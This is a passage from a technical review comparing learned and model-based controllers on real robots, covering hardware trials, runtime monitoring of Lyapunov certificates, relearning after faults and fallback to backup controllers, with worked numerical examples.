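On the acrobot, MC-PILCO had the worst robustness in simulation but was the most reliable controller on the real machine, while EvolSAC had the best and succeeded once. This is partly because the MC-PILCO team retrained its controller for the hardware phase, using a Gaussian-process model fitted to data from the real pendulum, whereas the EvolSAC team could not attend and so didn't tune its controller on site. Even so, simulation tests at 21 levels of each disturbance predicted little about performance on the hardware. A Lyapunov proof for the same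 simulator would have had the same weakness if the simulator was wrong.

Other learned controllers have transferred well to hardware. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that all 30 hardware trials ended within 4 cm and 8.6° of the target, so the failure rate for targets chosen in the same way is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* describes a humanoid that walked on surfaces it had not trained on. A quadrotor in *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) reached its waypoints in two flights but lost altitude at the start, which the paper attributes to an aggressive policy, communication delays and a mismatch in the low-level controller.

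### Head-to-head trials

Few trials from 2025 and 2026 run model-based and data-driven controllers on the same machine, and those on the balancing robot and the wheeled robot are unusual in including a certificate. No trial described here compares how often a certified data-driven controller and a certified model-based one fail inside their certified regions.

In the trials without certificates, learned controllers mostly performed better. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*, Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared a learned walking policy with predictive control on a child-sized humanoid, and the policy coped better with different surfaces. They had trained it with action delays of up to 40 milliseconds, mass errors of up to 20% and frequent shoves. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) found that, on a soft pneumatic arm,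 a controller based on equations of motion tracked less accurately than data-driven predictive control because the equations were inaccurate.

*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* found that a policy trained on the real actuator beat a fixed-gain controller on every test signal except one. The fixed gains were the largest values the policy could choose, so a better-tuned fixed controller might have done better.

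Comparisons often use a poorly tuned classical controller, according to Kunapuli and colleagues. Earlier quadrotor studies often tuned the geometric controller by hand for hovering, then compared it with a policy trained on the test task. When both had the same objective, training trajectories and advance information about the path, the average position error in simulation was 0.12 m for the policy and 0.16 m for the geometric controller. The policy recovered faster from large deviations, but only the geometric controller's error went to zero.

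*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares model-based control, a learned policy and a combination of the two on one test bench with adjustable play in the drivetrain. It tests all five policies from repeated training runs instead of only the best. Other trials could copy this design, but many groups have yet to make such a comparison. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), which put a learned walking policy on a real quadruped, lists it as future work.

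### Monitoring the Lyapunov function

Nobody can check all five assumptions in advance, but engineers can watch for violations while the machine runs. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) monitor the certificate along with the controller. A finite recording can show that V has failed to fall, although it can't show that a trajectory will never converge. Their monitor estimates V's rate of change from two successive samples, so any alarm comes at least one sample late. The estimate's error is proportional to the sampling interval.

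Disturbances delay the alarm further. In the example, V may rise harmlessly while |x| ≤ 0.2, so the monitor has to ignore that range. If the actuator fails at x = 0.05, the state takes eight steps to grow past 0.2.

The monitor can also miss a serious fault. If the actuator loses half its strength, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.85x. V still falls at every step, so the monitor raises no alarm, although the plant is now much closer to instability. Comparing each new state with the predicted 0.5x can catch this fault in one step. From x = 1, the next state is 0.85 instead of 0.5, and the error of 0.35 is well above the allowed 0.1. This test needs a prediction of the closed loop, which a direct method can also provide if its data determine the loop.

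Neither test catches a constant sensor error. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the true state settles at −0.14 and the reading at −0.04. The readings look like those of a loop with an accurate sensor and a disturbance of 0.02.

### Relearning and falling back

After an alarm, the engineer can collect new data and redesign the controller. Yu and colleagues retrain the controller and the certificate on the states where violations occurred, and repeat this until the monitor finds no more violations. The result covers only the observed behaviour, so it isn't a proof for all states.

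Relearning is also slow compared with many failures. The wheeled robot's 24 samples took 12 seconds to record, and the balancing robot could not stay upright that long without a working controller. Like any identification under feedback, relearning needs extra excitation, which disturbs a machine that is already malfunctioning. MC-PILCO avoided this problem by relearning between attempts, when a fall did no harm. If the actuator has failed completely, new data can confirm the fault, but no controller can correct it.

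A simpler backup controller can act sooner. Suppose the learned controller for the example plant crashes and outputs zero when x = 0.2, and the actuator limit is |u| ≤ 1. At the eighteenth step, |x| reaches 5, and from then on no controller can bring the plant back. The backup therefore has up to 17 steps to take over, or fewer if disturbances push x in the same direction.

The backup controller needs its own certified region, and the switch has to happen inside it. On the tank, a learned controller with u = −1.9x converges from x = 1, but the backup u = −0.7x diverges from there. To keep this backup available at all times, an engineer has to keep the state within 0.71, giving up part of the learned controller's larger region. The backup also uses the same sensors and actuators, so it can't help if one of them caused the failure.
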